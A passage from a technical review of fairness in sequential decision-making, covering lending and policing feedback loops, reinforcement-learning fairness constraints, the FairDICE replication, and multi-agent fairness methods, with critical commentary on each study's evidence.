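| Leg-up | Parity | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| Lack of motivation | None | 44% | 56% | 12 |
| Lack of motivation | Parity | 40% | 60% | 20 |

In both cases, parity gives group A more loans and group B fewer. This narrows the gap between the groups if loans help people qualify and widens it if loans discourage them from qualifying. Zhang and colleagues proved that this holds generally for both demographic parity and equal opportunity, provided that equally qualified people in the two groups have the same distribution of scores.

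If those distributions differ, a fairness rule can also create a gap between groups that would have become equal without it. In one leg-up case, where unqualified people in one group tend to have lower scores, equal opportunity always narrows the gap if a good loan earns enough, while parity may narrow the gap or reverse it. Support that makes people more likely to become or stay qualified is more dependable, because it always raises the equilibrium qualification rate of the group that receives it. Such support may also be necessary, because no choice of thresholds can equalize two groups whose responses differ too much.

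People can also stop applying. Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, simulated applicants who give up after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how the lender treats their peers. Measuring demographic parity only among people who still apply can then be misleading. If 100 people in each group want a loan but half of one group has stopped applying, a lender that approves 40% of each group's applicants satisfies this measure while making 40 loans to one group and 20 to the other.

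### Records that depend on past patrols

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies how an algorithm that assigns patrols can distort police records. It models two areas and one police officer with an urn of colored balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its color shows the area. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that color. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same color goes into the urn.

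When both areas have the same crime rate, the officer never learns this from the records. The share of patrols settles at a random level, and the odds of each level depend on the balls in the urn at the start. When the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually patrols only the area with the 11% rate. The slightly higher chance of finding crime there adds more records, which lead to more patrols and still more records.

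Ensign and colleagues tested the model with data on drug crime in Oakland from an earlier study by Lum and Isaac. The area with the most police records had 609 incidents, and a randomly chosen area had 7. Based on health surveys, the first area had an estimated 3.69 drug-use incidents a day and the second had 2.36. The first area had 87 times as many records but only 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. If officers had been assigned in proportion to estimated drug use, 61% would have gone to the first area. In simulations of 1,000 days, the share sent there approached 100%.

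Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they do not depend on patrols. Ensign and colleagues also compared the two areas with the most records, where the correct share for the first is 57%. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, their formula gives about 60%. That error is small, but the calculation assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding more records from areas that receive more patrols. If one of two areas gets 90% of patrols, the system ignores 90% of the crimes officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. In simulations, this brought the urn model to the correct shares. It also brought PredPol, a commercial policing system, close to them on average, though its predictions remained noisy. A police department could filter the data this way without changing the software.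 But the method assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, and this skew might make the remedy fail.

### Outcomes for people the lender refuses

Adjusting the records works in the policing model because the officer has some chance of visiting either area. A lender with a fixed threshold never lends to people below it, so it doesn't learn whether they would have repaid.

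Lee and colleagues call this "feedback uncertainty" and distinguish it from five other kinds of uncertainty. These concern which existing inequalities a decision-maker should correct, whether the data represent the population, whether the features measure the right thing, whether a better model exists, and how certain each prediction is. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. More data on existing borrowers can make predictions about similar people more precise, but it can't show what refused applicants would have done.

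Lee and colleagues simulated ten quarters of lending with synthetic applicants, because real data contain no outcomes for refused loans and common fairness datasets don't follow decisions over time. Each simulated lender knew every applicant's outcome in the first quarter and only its borrowers' outcomes after that. They compared a lender that never experimented, three that lent to some applicants they were uncertain about, and one that included estimated outcomes for refused applicants in its training objective.

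When the recorded outcomes were biased, the last method reduced differences between the groups with little or no loss of profit. The other four methods gave very similar results as this bias increased, including the one that explored only among applicants whose confidence intervals overlapped the threshold. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that exploration itself makes lending fairer.

The successful method also has a problem, because its printed training formula does not match the paper's definition of utility. The definition counts refusing a good payer as a loss, but the formula adds the profit the lender would have expected from that loan. For refused applicants, this term rises whenever the model raises its estimate of their chance of repaying, whatever the evidence. If the code follows the printed formula, some of the improvement may come from raising these estimates across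 the board.

### Assumed responses and real ones

These models show that a fairness rule doesn't always benefit the group it protects, since they include several cases where a rule backfires. They can't establish how often this happens, because that depends on numbers the researchers chose. For example, Zhang and colleagues ran simulations on COMPAS, an American dataset for predicting who will reoffend, and tried 125 combinations of responses for each type of behavior. In the lack-of-motivation case, 29% of the combinations produced reoffending rates that kept oscillating instead of settling. The 29% is a share of the combinations tested, and real populations could oscillate far more or less often.

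Most of the real data in these studies describes the starting population. The credit data give each group's scores and repayment rates. Liu and colleagues assumed the 75-point gain and 150-point loss, and Zhang and colleagues assumed the probabilities of becoming or staying qualified. The Oakland study uses real police records and survey-based estimates of drug use, but simulates the patrols and what they find.

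Researchers can at least check which assumptions change the result. *FairSense* separates settings the lender controls, such as its approval threshold, from those it doesn't, such as how credit scores respond to a default. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that training and leadership improved repayment in group lending. This research supports a leg-up effect for borrowers who receive such help, but it doesn't provide the probabilities the model requires.

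*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) restates Liu and colleagues' model as a set of causal equations and discusses off-policy evaluation, which estimates the effects of a new policy from data collected under an old one. Researchers could use this method to apply the model to a bank's records, but only if the old policy sometimes lent to the kind of people the new one would accept. If the bank used a strict cut-off, they could instead compare the later scores of applicants just above and just below it, who are otherwise nearly alike. This would estimate the effect of a loan on applicants near the cut-off, but not on the much riskier applicants whom demographic parity might require the bank to accept.

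## Experiments with a single learner, and fairness over time

In most population models, researchers fix a decision rule and calculate its effects. In the experiments below, a learner instead finds a policy in a simulated environment, and a fairness measure limits or guides it. How that measure accounts for time matters because a policy can be fair in every round but unfair overall, as the many-round lending simulations showed.

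### Counting fairness over several rounds

Suppose a lender decides on qualified applicants, meaning people who would repay, from two groups:

| Qualified applicants approved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Round one | 10 of 100 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Round two | 9 of 10 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Both rounds | 19 of 110 (17%) | 91 of 110 (83%) |

The lender satisfies equal opportunity in each round. Over both rounds, though, a qualified member of group B is almost five times as likely to get a loan as a qualified member of group A, because most of group A applied when the lender was approving few people.

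Wen and colleagues define fairness as **equal returns**, which compares the discounted benefit that an average member of each group receives over time. If the lender adds up each group's discounted approval rates, both groups get 0.1 + 0.9γ, and the gap disappears.

**Stepwise fairness** requires equality in every round. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, apply either demographic parity or equal opportunity in each round. The lender in the example satisfies the equal-opportunity version.

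**The long-term benefit rate** divides a group's total benefit by its total need. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, define it for group $g$ as

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t S_g(t)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t D_g(t)\big]}.$$

Here $S_g(t)$ is the "supply" in round $t$, such as loans to qualified applicants, and $D_g(t)$ is the "demand", such as the number of qualified applicants. Without discounting, the rates in the example are 17% and 83%, a gap of 65 percentage points.

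Xu and colleagues object that adding up per-round rates weights people differently depending on when they apply. One approval in group A counts for 1/100 in round one but 1/10 in round two. If the lender moved one of A's approvals from round two to round one, A's rates would become 11% and 80%, and A would now appear disadvantaged when the rates are added up. A lender that wanted to look fair would therefore avoid the extra approval in round one, even though A would receive 19 loans either way.

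The objection matters little in Wen and colleagues' own model, where the same people apply at every step, so each group's demand is constant and both methods give the same answer. It matters when the number of applicants changes. The benefit rate also depends partly on timing, because its formula discounts later rounds. Moving an approval to a different round leaves the rate unchanged only if γ = 1.

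The benefit rate allows a lender to balance its totals by favoring one group first and the other later. Stepwise fairness avoids this weakness. A lender can satisfy both requirements if it keeps its approval rate the same in every round, or if the two groups' qualified applicants arrive in the same proportions over time.

Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, define long-term fairness as groups ending up with the same distribution of features, such as credit scores. Equal lending decisions don't guarantee this, since a bank might equalize loans by setting a lower threshold for one group without narrowing the gap in scores. Hu and colleagues treat fair decisions along the way as a separate requirement, partly because the law may demand it. In three simulations, they trained learners to balance reward with both kinds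 of fairness.

### Constraints on the learner

Wen and colleagues tested their constraint on simulated lending, using credit scores for white applicants and for a combined group of Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. They allowed the two groups' discounted shares of loans to differ by at most 10 percentage points. Their algorithm samples many policies and favors those closest to meeting the limit. Once enough policies meet it, the algorithm favors the most profitable of those.

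| Policy | Bank's reward | Gap between groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores race, no fairness constraint | 10.43 | 42 |
| Parity, assuming that decisions don't change applicants | 10.41 | 14 |
| Parity, taking those changes into account | 10.40 | 10 |
| Same chance of a loan for everyone | 10.00 | 0 |

The constraint reduced the gap from 42 points to 10 and lowered the bank's reward by only 0.3%. But parity could not have lowered the reward by more than about 4% in this test, because careful selection adds only that much. The policy in the last row ignores credit records altogether and still earns 96% of the highest reward, because the researchers chose an interest rate at which the bank profits from the average applicant. They also set several of the model's parameters by intuition, since the credit data do not track people over time.

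Wen and colleagues proved that in some MDPs no policy satisfies parity. A policy that satisfies parity always exists when people's benefit depends only on the decision, as with a loan offer, because the lender can treat everyone alike.

Deng and colleagues simulated eight-step episodes with Black and white applicants at five credit-score levels. They compared their learner with one that had no fairness rule and one that was penalized for unfairness. For a given reward, their method produced smaller gaps than the others. They also proved that, after $k$ episodes, the average gap shrinks roughly as $k^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes about eight times as many episodes. The learner can therefore still break the "every step" rule in early episodes.

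The simulation differs from ordinary lending in two ways. Among applicants with the same score, a qualified member of one group earns the lender nine times as much as one from the other, so a learner without constraints is strongly rewarded for discriminating. The training data also include whether refused applicants were qualified, which a real lender doesn't know.

Xu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the learner's return that grows with the square of the gap in benefit rates. A ratio of two totals is not itself a total, so standard algorithms cannot handle it directly. The researchers therefore split the effect of a small change into two parts:

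$$\Delta\!\left(\frac{S}{D}\right) \approx \frac{\Delta S}{D} - \frac{S\,\Delta D}{D^2}.$$

Supply and demand are both sums over time, so a standard algorithm can estimate how an action affects each. Xu and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common deep RL algorithm that changes its policy in small steps.

The second part of the formula can give the learner an incentive to make people unqualified. In the example, one more loan to a qualified member of group A raises the group's rate by about 0.9 points. Making one refused member unqualified also raises it, by about 0.16 points, because fewer people then need a loan. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that demand may need its own constraint and show how to add one.

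Their three simulations cover lending, vaccination in a social network, and allocating 30 units of attention among five sites where incidents occur. In lending, their method reached a bias of 0.02, 87.5% lower than PPO without a fairness term. In the vaccination test, it reached a bias of 0.01 and earned as much reward as ordinary PPO. A simpler method that subtracted past bias from each immediate reward reached the same bias but earned much less reward. How the learner receives the fairness signal can therefore affect how much reward it loses, even when the final level of fairness is the same.

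### Policies that remember past treatment

A welfare function can replace the usual objective rather than constrain it. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer adapted three deep RL algorithms to maximize the generalized Gini function, which gives extra weight to the users with the lowest returns. They proved that policies without memory are enough to find fair solutions in their setting, where the function applies to average returns.

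Fairness within a single run can require memory. In the earlier example, the server's best second choice depended on which user it had already served.

In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) describe fairness as "inherently non-Markovian" because it often depends on the history of decisions and not only on the current state. They also argue that people often need to assess fairness during a process as well as at its end. They distinguish several types of fairness, including long-term, anytime and periodic, and study how memory helps a learner achieve them. Their algorithm augments its own training data to learn from fewer samples.

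The obvious form of memory is a running total for every user, but the number of possible totals grows with time. With five users who can each receive between 0 and 1,000 loans, there are about $10^{15}$ combinations. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes letting old treatment fade. A simple version of such a memory is

$$m_t = \lambda m_{t-1} + r_t,$$

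where $r_t$ is what the user has just received and λ is below 1. If λ = 0.9 and a user can get at most one loan per step, $m_t$ never exceeds 10, however long the system runs. Because the memory becomes part of the state, standard RL methods still apply.

A fading memory makes learning easier, but it also changes what the system treats as fair. With λ = 0.9, a loan given 22 steps ago counts about a tenth as much as a new one. That may suit a bandwidth scheduler, because a slow connection an hour ago hardly matters now. It suits lending less well, because a refusal can affect someone's finances for years. The choice of λ therefore needs a moral justification as well as a technical one.

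### Correcting a policy after training

The method that Siddique, Li and colleagues use to adjust a trained policy also relies on memory. Their system, QFair, keeps a running total of each user's rewards, which its welfare network uses to score each action. The corrected policy is

$$\pi'(a \mid s, R) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{\tilde Q((s,R),a)/\beta},$$

where $R$ is the list of totals, $\tilde Q$ is the estimated welfare gain, and a smaller β makes the correction stronger. This has the same form as the solution to the RLHF problem, with the welfare estimate in place of the reward model's score.

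The theory of Siddique, Li and colleagues doesn't quite match its stated aim of maximizing the welfare of average returns. The rewards they define add up to the welfare of one run, so their theorem is about the average welfare of individual runs. For the Gini function, this average is never larger than the welfare of average returns, so any policy scores at least as well on the intended measure. The average also takes account of unfairness within a run.

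One test uses a 10 × 10 grid where an agent harvests four crops that regrow at different rates. Fairness here means harvesting all four crops, so it concerns objectives and not people. The researchers compared policies trained for total reward with three standard algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN), the same policies with QFair's correction, and versions trained on the Gini function from the start.

| Algorithm and method | Total reward | Lowest crop | Highest crop |
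|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| PPO, corrected afterwards | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| PPO, trained on welfare | 483 | 52 | 203 |
| A2C, reward only | 600 | 0.01 | 600 |
| A2C, corrected afterwards | 695 | 0.02 | 625 |
| A2C, trained on welfare | 614 | 0.00 | 613 |
| DQN, reward only | 530 | 0.09 | 506 |
| DQN, corrected afterwards | 639 | 0.22 | 574 |
| DQN, trained on welfare | 619 | 0.05 | 559 |

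Siddique, Li and colleagues describe the corrected policies as both fair and efficient. They are more efficient, but the lowest-yielding crop still produces almost nothing, and one crop supplies about 90% of the total. A likely reason is that the correction has little effect on actions the original policy almost never takes. Welfare training with PPO gave the lowest-yielding crop a non-negligible share but reduced the total by 31%. With A2C and DQN, welfare training did not help that crop at all, so a suitable objective does not guarantee that the algorithm will find a fair policy.

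The correction worked better in a simulation of two endangered species, sea otters and the abalone they eat. Across 20 runs with different random seeds, the corrected policies produced the most equal populations and the highest minimum population. The base policy may matter, since a correction can achieve more when that policy already takes the actions that help the weaker species.

### Offering a set of trade-offs

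Cimpean and colleagues built FAReL around a single network that takes the desired result on each objective as an input, so stakeholders can choose among trade-offs without retraining the network.

One test simulates hiring for a team of 100, with applicants based on Belgian population statistics. The other simulates checks on credit-card transactions from two continents. In the hiring test, policies trained only for performance already treated men and women almost equally, and adding fairness objectives reduced reward only slightly. This is weak evidence that fairness generally requires little loss of reward, because the simulation contained little conflict between good hiring and group fairness.

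Individual fairness was harder to achieve. One measure of it compared the action probabilities for every pair of applicants, and the other checked whether each applicant got the same decision as their five most similar peers. Policies that did well on one measure tended to do poorly on the other, so stakeholders would have to decide what "similar treatment" means before choosing a policy.

The trade-offs were larger in fraud detection, where the two continents had different rates of fraud. Cimpean and colleagues put fraud at about 10% of transactions overall, but at 44% and 73% on the two continents with the most transactions. Those figures can't all describe the same data, so it is hard to judge how realistic these trade-offs were. The experiments also don't test whether stakeholders can choose well from the resulting set of policies.

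### FairDICE and its replication

A lender or hospital may be unable to let a learner experiment, so some methods learn only from stored records. The simplest is behavior cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. *FairDICE* (2025) introduced a method that weights each recorded action, so the learner imitates some more than others. It also learns how much each objective should count to maximize an alpha-fair measure, such as the product of returns.

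On a benchmark of simulated robots that must balance objectives such as speed and energy use, *FairDICE* reported matching or beating the best results from a search over many combinations of weights for existing methods. Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, found that an error in the code had reduced the method to behavior cloning in these tests, so the fairness mechanism did not contribute to the results. The original authors confirmed the error.

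The program should have multiplied each action's weight by its imitation score, which measures how well the policy imitated that action, and then added up the results. Instead, it multiplied every weight by every action's score. Suppose two recorded actions have weights of 2 and 0 and imitation scores of $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. The correct sum is $2\ell_1$, so the learner should ignore the second action. The faulty program calculated $(2+0)(\ell_1+\ell_2)$, which gives both actions the same weight.

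The error also made the method look more reliable than it was. The original paper found that performance hardly changed with β, the setting that determines how far the policy may depart from the records, but only because the error kept β from affecting the policy. In the corrected version, performance depended heavily on β, and most values gave worse results than behavior cloning. With the best value for each task, the method was comparable to cloning on most of the benchmark and clearly better on one simulated robot.

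Adema and colleagues suspect that the problem went unnoticed on the benchmark because its records came from policies that behaved similarly, so imitating them could produce a good balance without any concern for fairness. The available cloning baseline also lacked some training techniques that *FairDICE* used, so it performed worse. A cloning baseline with the same techniques would have matched the reported results, showing that the fairness mechanism contributed nothing.

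The experiments supported the theory better in environments with few states and actions, where the code had no such error. In one of these environments, an agent starts in one room and can reach a goal in any of three others. It learned from records of random behavior to reach all three goals about equally often. A stronger aversion to inequality made the results more equal but slightly reduced total reward.

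The replication also tested FairDICE on unequal records, in which 80% of visits went to one goal and 10% to each of the other two. A policy that copied this pattern would score about 0.5 on Jain's index, where 1 means perfect equality. FairDICE scored 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.9 when the records were balanced. In a simulation with 100 people in five groups, it came close to a fair policy when given random records but failed when given biased ones.

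This is a serious limitation for lending, where the available records usually come from past decisions that may have been unfair. Choosing β is also difficult because the natural way to compare values is to test the resulting policies on real people, which learning from records is supposed to avoid.

### What fairness costs in reward

The measured loss of reward from fairness ranges from 31%, for PPO trained on welfare in the harvest test, to zero. In some tests, fairness came with higher reward. PPO's total rose by 15% after the correction, and in Xu and colleagues' attention test, a stronger fairness penalty led to slightly higher reward.

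Since a fairness requirement cannot raise the best achievable reward, these gains show that the learner used for comparison had not found the best policy. The requirement may have led the new learner to useful actions that the comparison learner underused. That is a benefit in practice, but a better search for reward might have found the same actions without a fairness requirement.

Fairness sometimes lowers the total reward no matter which algorithm is used. In the server example, the highest possible total is 6, but serving each user once gives 5, so any algorithm that gives each user one turn loses a sixth of the total. If both users gained the same amount from being served, taking turns would not reduce the total. The unavoidable part of the loss depends on the environment and the fairness definition, and the rest depends on how well the algorithm learns.

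Most of these experiments do not separate the two parts. Doing so requires knowing the best possible reward with and without the fairness requirement, which researchers can calculate only in small environments. Researchers should also report who bears the loss. In Wen and colleagues' test, the bank bears the 0.3% loss, and every loan counts as a benefit to the applicant, even one the applicant can't repay.

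### Fairness while a system is running

One gap the surveys identified is how to make a system fair throughout a run, not only at the end. Researchers now have several usable definitions of this kind of fairness, and Deng and colleagues have an algorithm whose fairness violations at each step provably shrink as it learns. This closes part of the gap for small environments that don't change. There is much less evidence about whether a policy stays fair once it is in use, when applicants or economic conditions may differ from those in training.

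Checking this requires deciding how far back to look. Cimpean and colleagues calculate fairness over a sliding window of the most recent decisions. In the example at the start of this section, a window covering one round would show equal approval rates, while a window covering both would show the 65-point gap. But in a long window, many old decisions can mask a recent change. In their experiments, longer windows led to policies with better group fairness, and the choice of window mattered more in fraud detection than in hiring.

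Short windows also make measurements noisy. If a lender approves half of all qualified applicants, the rate it records for a group of ten will typically be off by about 16 percentage points by chance. With 1,000 applicants, the typical error is under 2 points. Monitoring over short windows will therefore raise false alarms about small groups, while waiting for enough data will let real unfairness continue for longer.

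Cimpean and colleagues also tried a window that adjusts its length. It gives older decisions less weight and drops them once they barely change the fairness score. This saves computation, but it could discard evidence of a small bias that has built up over a long time.

They use their window during training to compute the learner's fairness signal. An operator could use the same calculation to monitor fairness after deployment, but only for measures it has the data to compute. A lender usually can't measure equal opportunity, because it doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

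QFair comes closer to correcting unfairness as it happens, because it updates each user's total after every action and uses the totals to choose the next action. However, its welfare network is fixed before deployment. If the environment changes, the network's estimates of which action would help may become inaccurate, even though the totals will still be accurate.

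## Experiments with many learning agents

Unequal treatment is harder to correct in multi-agent RL than with a single learner because it results from several changing policies instead of one. An agent with a fair share early in training may lose it later when a neighbor finds a better strategy.

The Job Scheduling test shows that a team can be productive while one of its members gets nothing. Four agents move around a 5 × 5 grid and share one server. In *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues let the agents learn independently. The server was busy 99% of the time, which is almost perfect if judged by the total, but the most successful agent used it for 90% of the time on average and the least successful never used it.

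Agents may also be unable to detect unfairness, because each observes only its own surroundings. In *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024) trained agents with such limited views to spread out over a set of goals. During training, the researchers assigned goals to minimize the longest trip and rewarded agents for travelling similar distances. The distances were 21% more even than those of agents trained on the most efficient assignments, but efficiency was 7% lower. Computing fair assignments requires knowing where every agent is, so the training supplied information that the agents lacked afterwards.

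*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* states that fairness is irrelevant when a team receives a single shared reward, since every agent's return is the same. This is true of the rewards, but the work may still be divided unfairly. For example, one robot may do all of it, or one driver may always get the longest trips.

### Three early designs

In 2019, Jiang and Lu introduced the Fair-Efficient Network (FEN). Its reward, described earlier, rises with the team's average earnings and falls as an agent's own earnings move away from that average. Suppose the four agents use the server 25% of the time on average, the largest possible reward per step is 1, and ε is 0.1. An agent at the average receives 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. An agent with twice the average and an agent with nothing each receive 0.25/1.1, or about 0.23.

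A single policy can hardly do well on this reward, because an agent should compete for the server when it is behind and give way when it is ahead. FEN therefore gives each agent several sub-policies and a controller that picks one every few steps. One sub-policy pursues the agent's own reward. The others learn to behave differently from one another, so the controller has alternatives when the agent is ahead. The agents estimate the team's average earnings by repeatedly exchanging figures with their neighbors, so no agent needs to see everyone's earnings.

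Zimmer et al. (2021) gave each agent two networks, a self-oriented one that learns to raise the agent's own return and a team-oriented one that learns to raise a welfare function of all agents' returns. Agents mostly follow the self-oriented network early in training and the team-oriented one later, because they need to learn to earn rewards before they can share them.

In 2022, Grupen and co-workers changed the form of the policy instead of the reward. A team's policy is equivariant if swapping two agents' situations also swaps their actions, so no agent has a fixed role such as always waiting. If the agents are equally capable and equally likely to start in each position, their expected rewards are equal. Rewards within a single episode can still be very unequal, and symmetry does not help an agent that is slower than the rest.

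Nguyen and colleagues recently ran the first two designs on Job Scheduling. With FEN, the least-served agent used the server 3% of the time and the most-served agent 62%. The self-oriented and team-oriented networks, trained on the generalized Gini function, gave one agent 98% of the time and another none. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the unequal shares to compressing fairness into a single welfare score. But an even split of the same server time would have scored higher on any generalized Gini function, so in this test the objective was sound and the training failed to optimize it.

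### A limit on unequal shares

Nguyen and colleagues propose to set a tolerance around the average outcome $\bar x$ and to count only what lies outside it. For agent $i$ with outcome $x_i$ and tolerance τ, the excess is

$$e_i = \max\big(0,\; |x_i - \bar x| - \tau \bar x\big).$$

Their measure, the Minimum Reallocation of Excess, is half the sum of the distances between each agent's excess and the average excess:

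$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |e_i - \bar e|.$$

The developer sets a limit on this measure. During training, a penalty applies to agents outside the tolerance. Its weight grows while the team is over the limit and shrinks while it is under, so the developer doesn't have to guess the right weight in advance. The method can be added to existing algorithms, including the standard COMA and WQMIX.

| Method on Job Scheduling | Server in use | Least-served agent | Most-served agent |
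|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | 98% | 0% | 83% |
| COMA with the limit | 95% | 3% | 61% |
| FEN | 93% | 3% | 62% |
| FEN with the limit | 94% | 5% | 52% |
| Self- and team-oriented networks | 99% | 0% | 98% |
| The same with the limit | 99% | 0% | 85% |
| WQMIX | 35% | 6% | 11% |
| WQMIX with the limit | 78% | 3% | 51% |

In three of the four cases, the most-served agent's share fell with little loss in use. In the fourth, WQMIX, the team became far more productive but much less equal. An even split would give each agent about 25%, but even in the best result shares ranged from 5% to 52%, far from the "near-equal outcomes" that Nguyen and colleagues describe.

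The measure has a serious flaw because it compares the sizes of the agents' deviations from the average and ignores their direction. If two agents each use the server half the time and the other two never use it, all four are equally far from the average, and $H$ is zero, as it would be under perfect equality. With only two agents, $H$ is always zero. Moving reward from a richer agent to a poorer one can also raise $H$, although Nguyen and colleagues state that it never does. For example, with outcomes of 0, 0, 10 and 10 and no tolerance, moving 2 from the last agent to the first raises $H$ from 0 to 2. A team could therefore meet the limit by letting half its members shut out the other half. The paper's results list only the lowest and highest shares, so it is unclear whether any team did this.

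### An arbitrator that adjusts bids

The methods described so far train the agents to be fair. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, object that real participants may not want to give anything up. In their method, GIFF, the agents still learn only to benefit themselves, and a central arbitrator makes the allocation fair without retraining them.

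Each agent reports its Q-value for every resource it could receive. Without a fairness rule, the arbitrator would choose the allocation with the highest total. GIFF adjusts the reports first, using a record of what each agent has earned so far. Say two drivers have earned 10 and 4, and a new trip is worth 3 to the first driver, who is closer, and 2 to the second. With the sum of logarithms as the fairness measure, the adjustment takes three steps:

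1. The arbitrator computes how much fairness would improve if a given driver got the trip. The gain is log(13/10) = 0.26 for the first driver and log(6/4) = 0.41 for the second.
2. It subtracts the average gain from giving the trip to someone else, and multiplies the result by how much the driver prefers the trip to their worst option (here waiting, worth nothing). This correction is about −0.43 for the first driver and +0.29 for the second.
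3. It combines the original value $Q$, the fairness gain $\Delta F$ and the correction $C$:

$$Q' = (1-\beta)\,Q + \beta\,(\Delta F + \delta\, C).$$

The weight β sets how much fairness counts, and δ sets the strength of the correction. Without the correction, the second driver gets the trip only if β is above 0.87. With δ = 0.5, a β of 0.67 is enough.

The correction matters most when an agent has to give up a resource. Kumar and Yeoh simulated four agents sharing one job over 100 steps. The agent holding the job earns 1 per step, but earns nothing in the step when it gives the job up. The total is 100 if one agent always keeps the job, 50 if the agents constantly take turns, and 96 under the best fair plan, in which each agent holds the job for one long stretch. Under the two welfare functions they tried, keeping the job always adds some fairness and giving it up adds none, so without the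 correction no agent would ever give it up. With suitable settings, GIFF came close to the best fair plan.

Kumar and Yeoh also prove that the sum of the separate fairness gains never exceeds the real gain in a round, for four common measures, and that raising β never lowers this sum. The proof assumes perfectly accurate Q-values and leaves out the correction, which the job test depends on.

Kumar and Yeoh's largest test used New York ride requests from 8 a.m. to noon and 1,000 simulated vehicles in Manhattan. They compared GIFF with the method from *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems* (2023), which considers only immediate effects. Earlier tests of that method had favored giving incentives only to passengers and drivers who were below average. Kumar and Yeoh found that, with a high enough fairness weight, this version made drivers' trips more unequal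 than using no fairness rule. GIFF kept reducing the inequality as the weight rose.

A third test assigned households to one of four kinds of homelessness assistance. It used estimated probabilities that a household would become homeless again, not learned Q-values, so it is weak evidence about RL. Kumar and Yeoh repeated the test for 38 household features, such as race, gender and family size, and GIFF could reduce inequality between groups by 60% for nine in ten of them. Each run dealt with one feature, so the test doesn't cover combinations of features. The inequality score also improves when a low-risk group's chances get worse.

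### Penalties for past and expected gaps

Fair-PPO carries group fairness over to multi-agent learning. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, added a penalty to the PPO algorithm that compares agents with and without a sensitive attribute:

$$a \sum_{x,y} |R_x - R_y| \;+\; b \sum_{x,y} |V_x - V_y|.$$

The first part is based on the rewards $R$ that the agents have already collected, and the second on the rewards $V$ that they can expect from the present state. A penalty based only on past rewards gives poor guidance early in training, when those rewards are mostly noise.

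In the test game, Allelopathic Harvest, some agents prefer red berries and others blue, and each side tries to fill the field with its own color. Half the agents on each side can move only every second turn, to represent an impairment. La Malfa and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 1 for each part. The best combinations reduced the gap in rewards between faster and slower agents by 50–60%. The largest reduction came from the forward-looking part alone, with a weight of 0.25.

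Fairness reduced everyone's reward by about half, which undercuts the result. With both weights at 1, the faster and slower agents each lost 47%, so the gap between them also shrank by 47%, but the slower agents were proportionally as far behind as before. Under the fairest policy, the slower agents kept 47% of their former reward and the faster ones 44%. If the slower agents had previously earned 80% as much as the faster ones, they would now earn about 85% as much. La Malfa and colleagues present the similar losses as a shared sacrifice, but the slower agents got very little in return.

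Only high values of both weights narrowed the gap between games in which no agent had the impairment and games in which all agents did. In the fairest case, the agents lost about 40% of their reward.

The version published by La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adds a hospital simulation in which agents coordinate operations for patients who differ in mobility and priority. Fair-PPO was again fairer but less efficient than PPO, and it performed about as well as other recent fair algorithms. The hospital is closer to a real application than the berry field, but if efficiency falls as much there, the objection about proportions still applies.

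### Social dilemmas

In the berry game, fairness and productivity pull in opposite directions. They need not in a social dilemma, where each agent gains by leaving the work to others and everyone loses if all do so. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, gave each agent an objective that includes the others' returns on a logarithmic scale:

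$$J_i = \log V_i + w \sum_{j \ne i} \log V_j.$$

With $w$ = 0 the agent is selfish. With $w$ = 1 all agents pursue proportional fairness, the product of everyone's returns.

Suppose two players earn 4 each if both cooperate, but a player who cheats a cooperator earns 6 and leaves the other with 1. Cooperation is stable if log 4 + $w$ log 4 is at least log 6 + $w$ log 1, which requires a $w$ of at least about 0.29. If the players added up plain returns instead, $w$ would have to be at least about 0.67. The logarithm lowers the required $w$ because it reflects proportional changes, and the victim loses 75% of their return while the cheater gains only 50%.

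The main experiment used CleanUp, a game in which agents earn reward by picking apples, but apples grow only if an agent cleans the river. Teams of seven agents trained on either total reward or proportional fairness with $w$ = 1. The team trained on total reward picked about 40 apples per episode, and only two of its members learned to pick any. Its Gini index, which runs from 0 for equal shares towards 1 when one agent has everything, was near 0.8. The team trained on proportional fairness picked about 120 apples and shared them fairly evenly.

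As in the single-learner tests where fairness came with higher reward, the gain shows that the comparison team had trained badly. Xu and colleagues give the plausible explanation that an agent credited for everyone's apples can't tell which ones its own actions helped to grow. Their objective divides each agent's signal by its expected return, which reduces this noise. In line with this explanation, the best value of $w$ was 0.7, and full concern for others gave the worst results of the settings they tried. Xu and colleagues also note that seven agents put little pressure on the apple supply, so the game did not test fairness under real scarcity.

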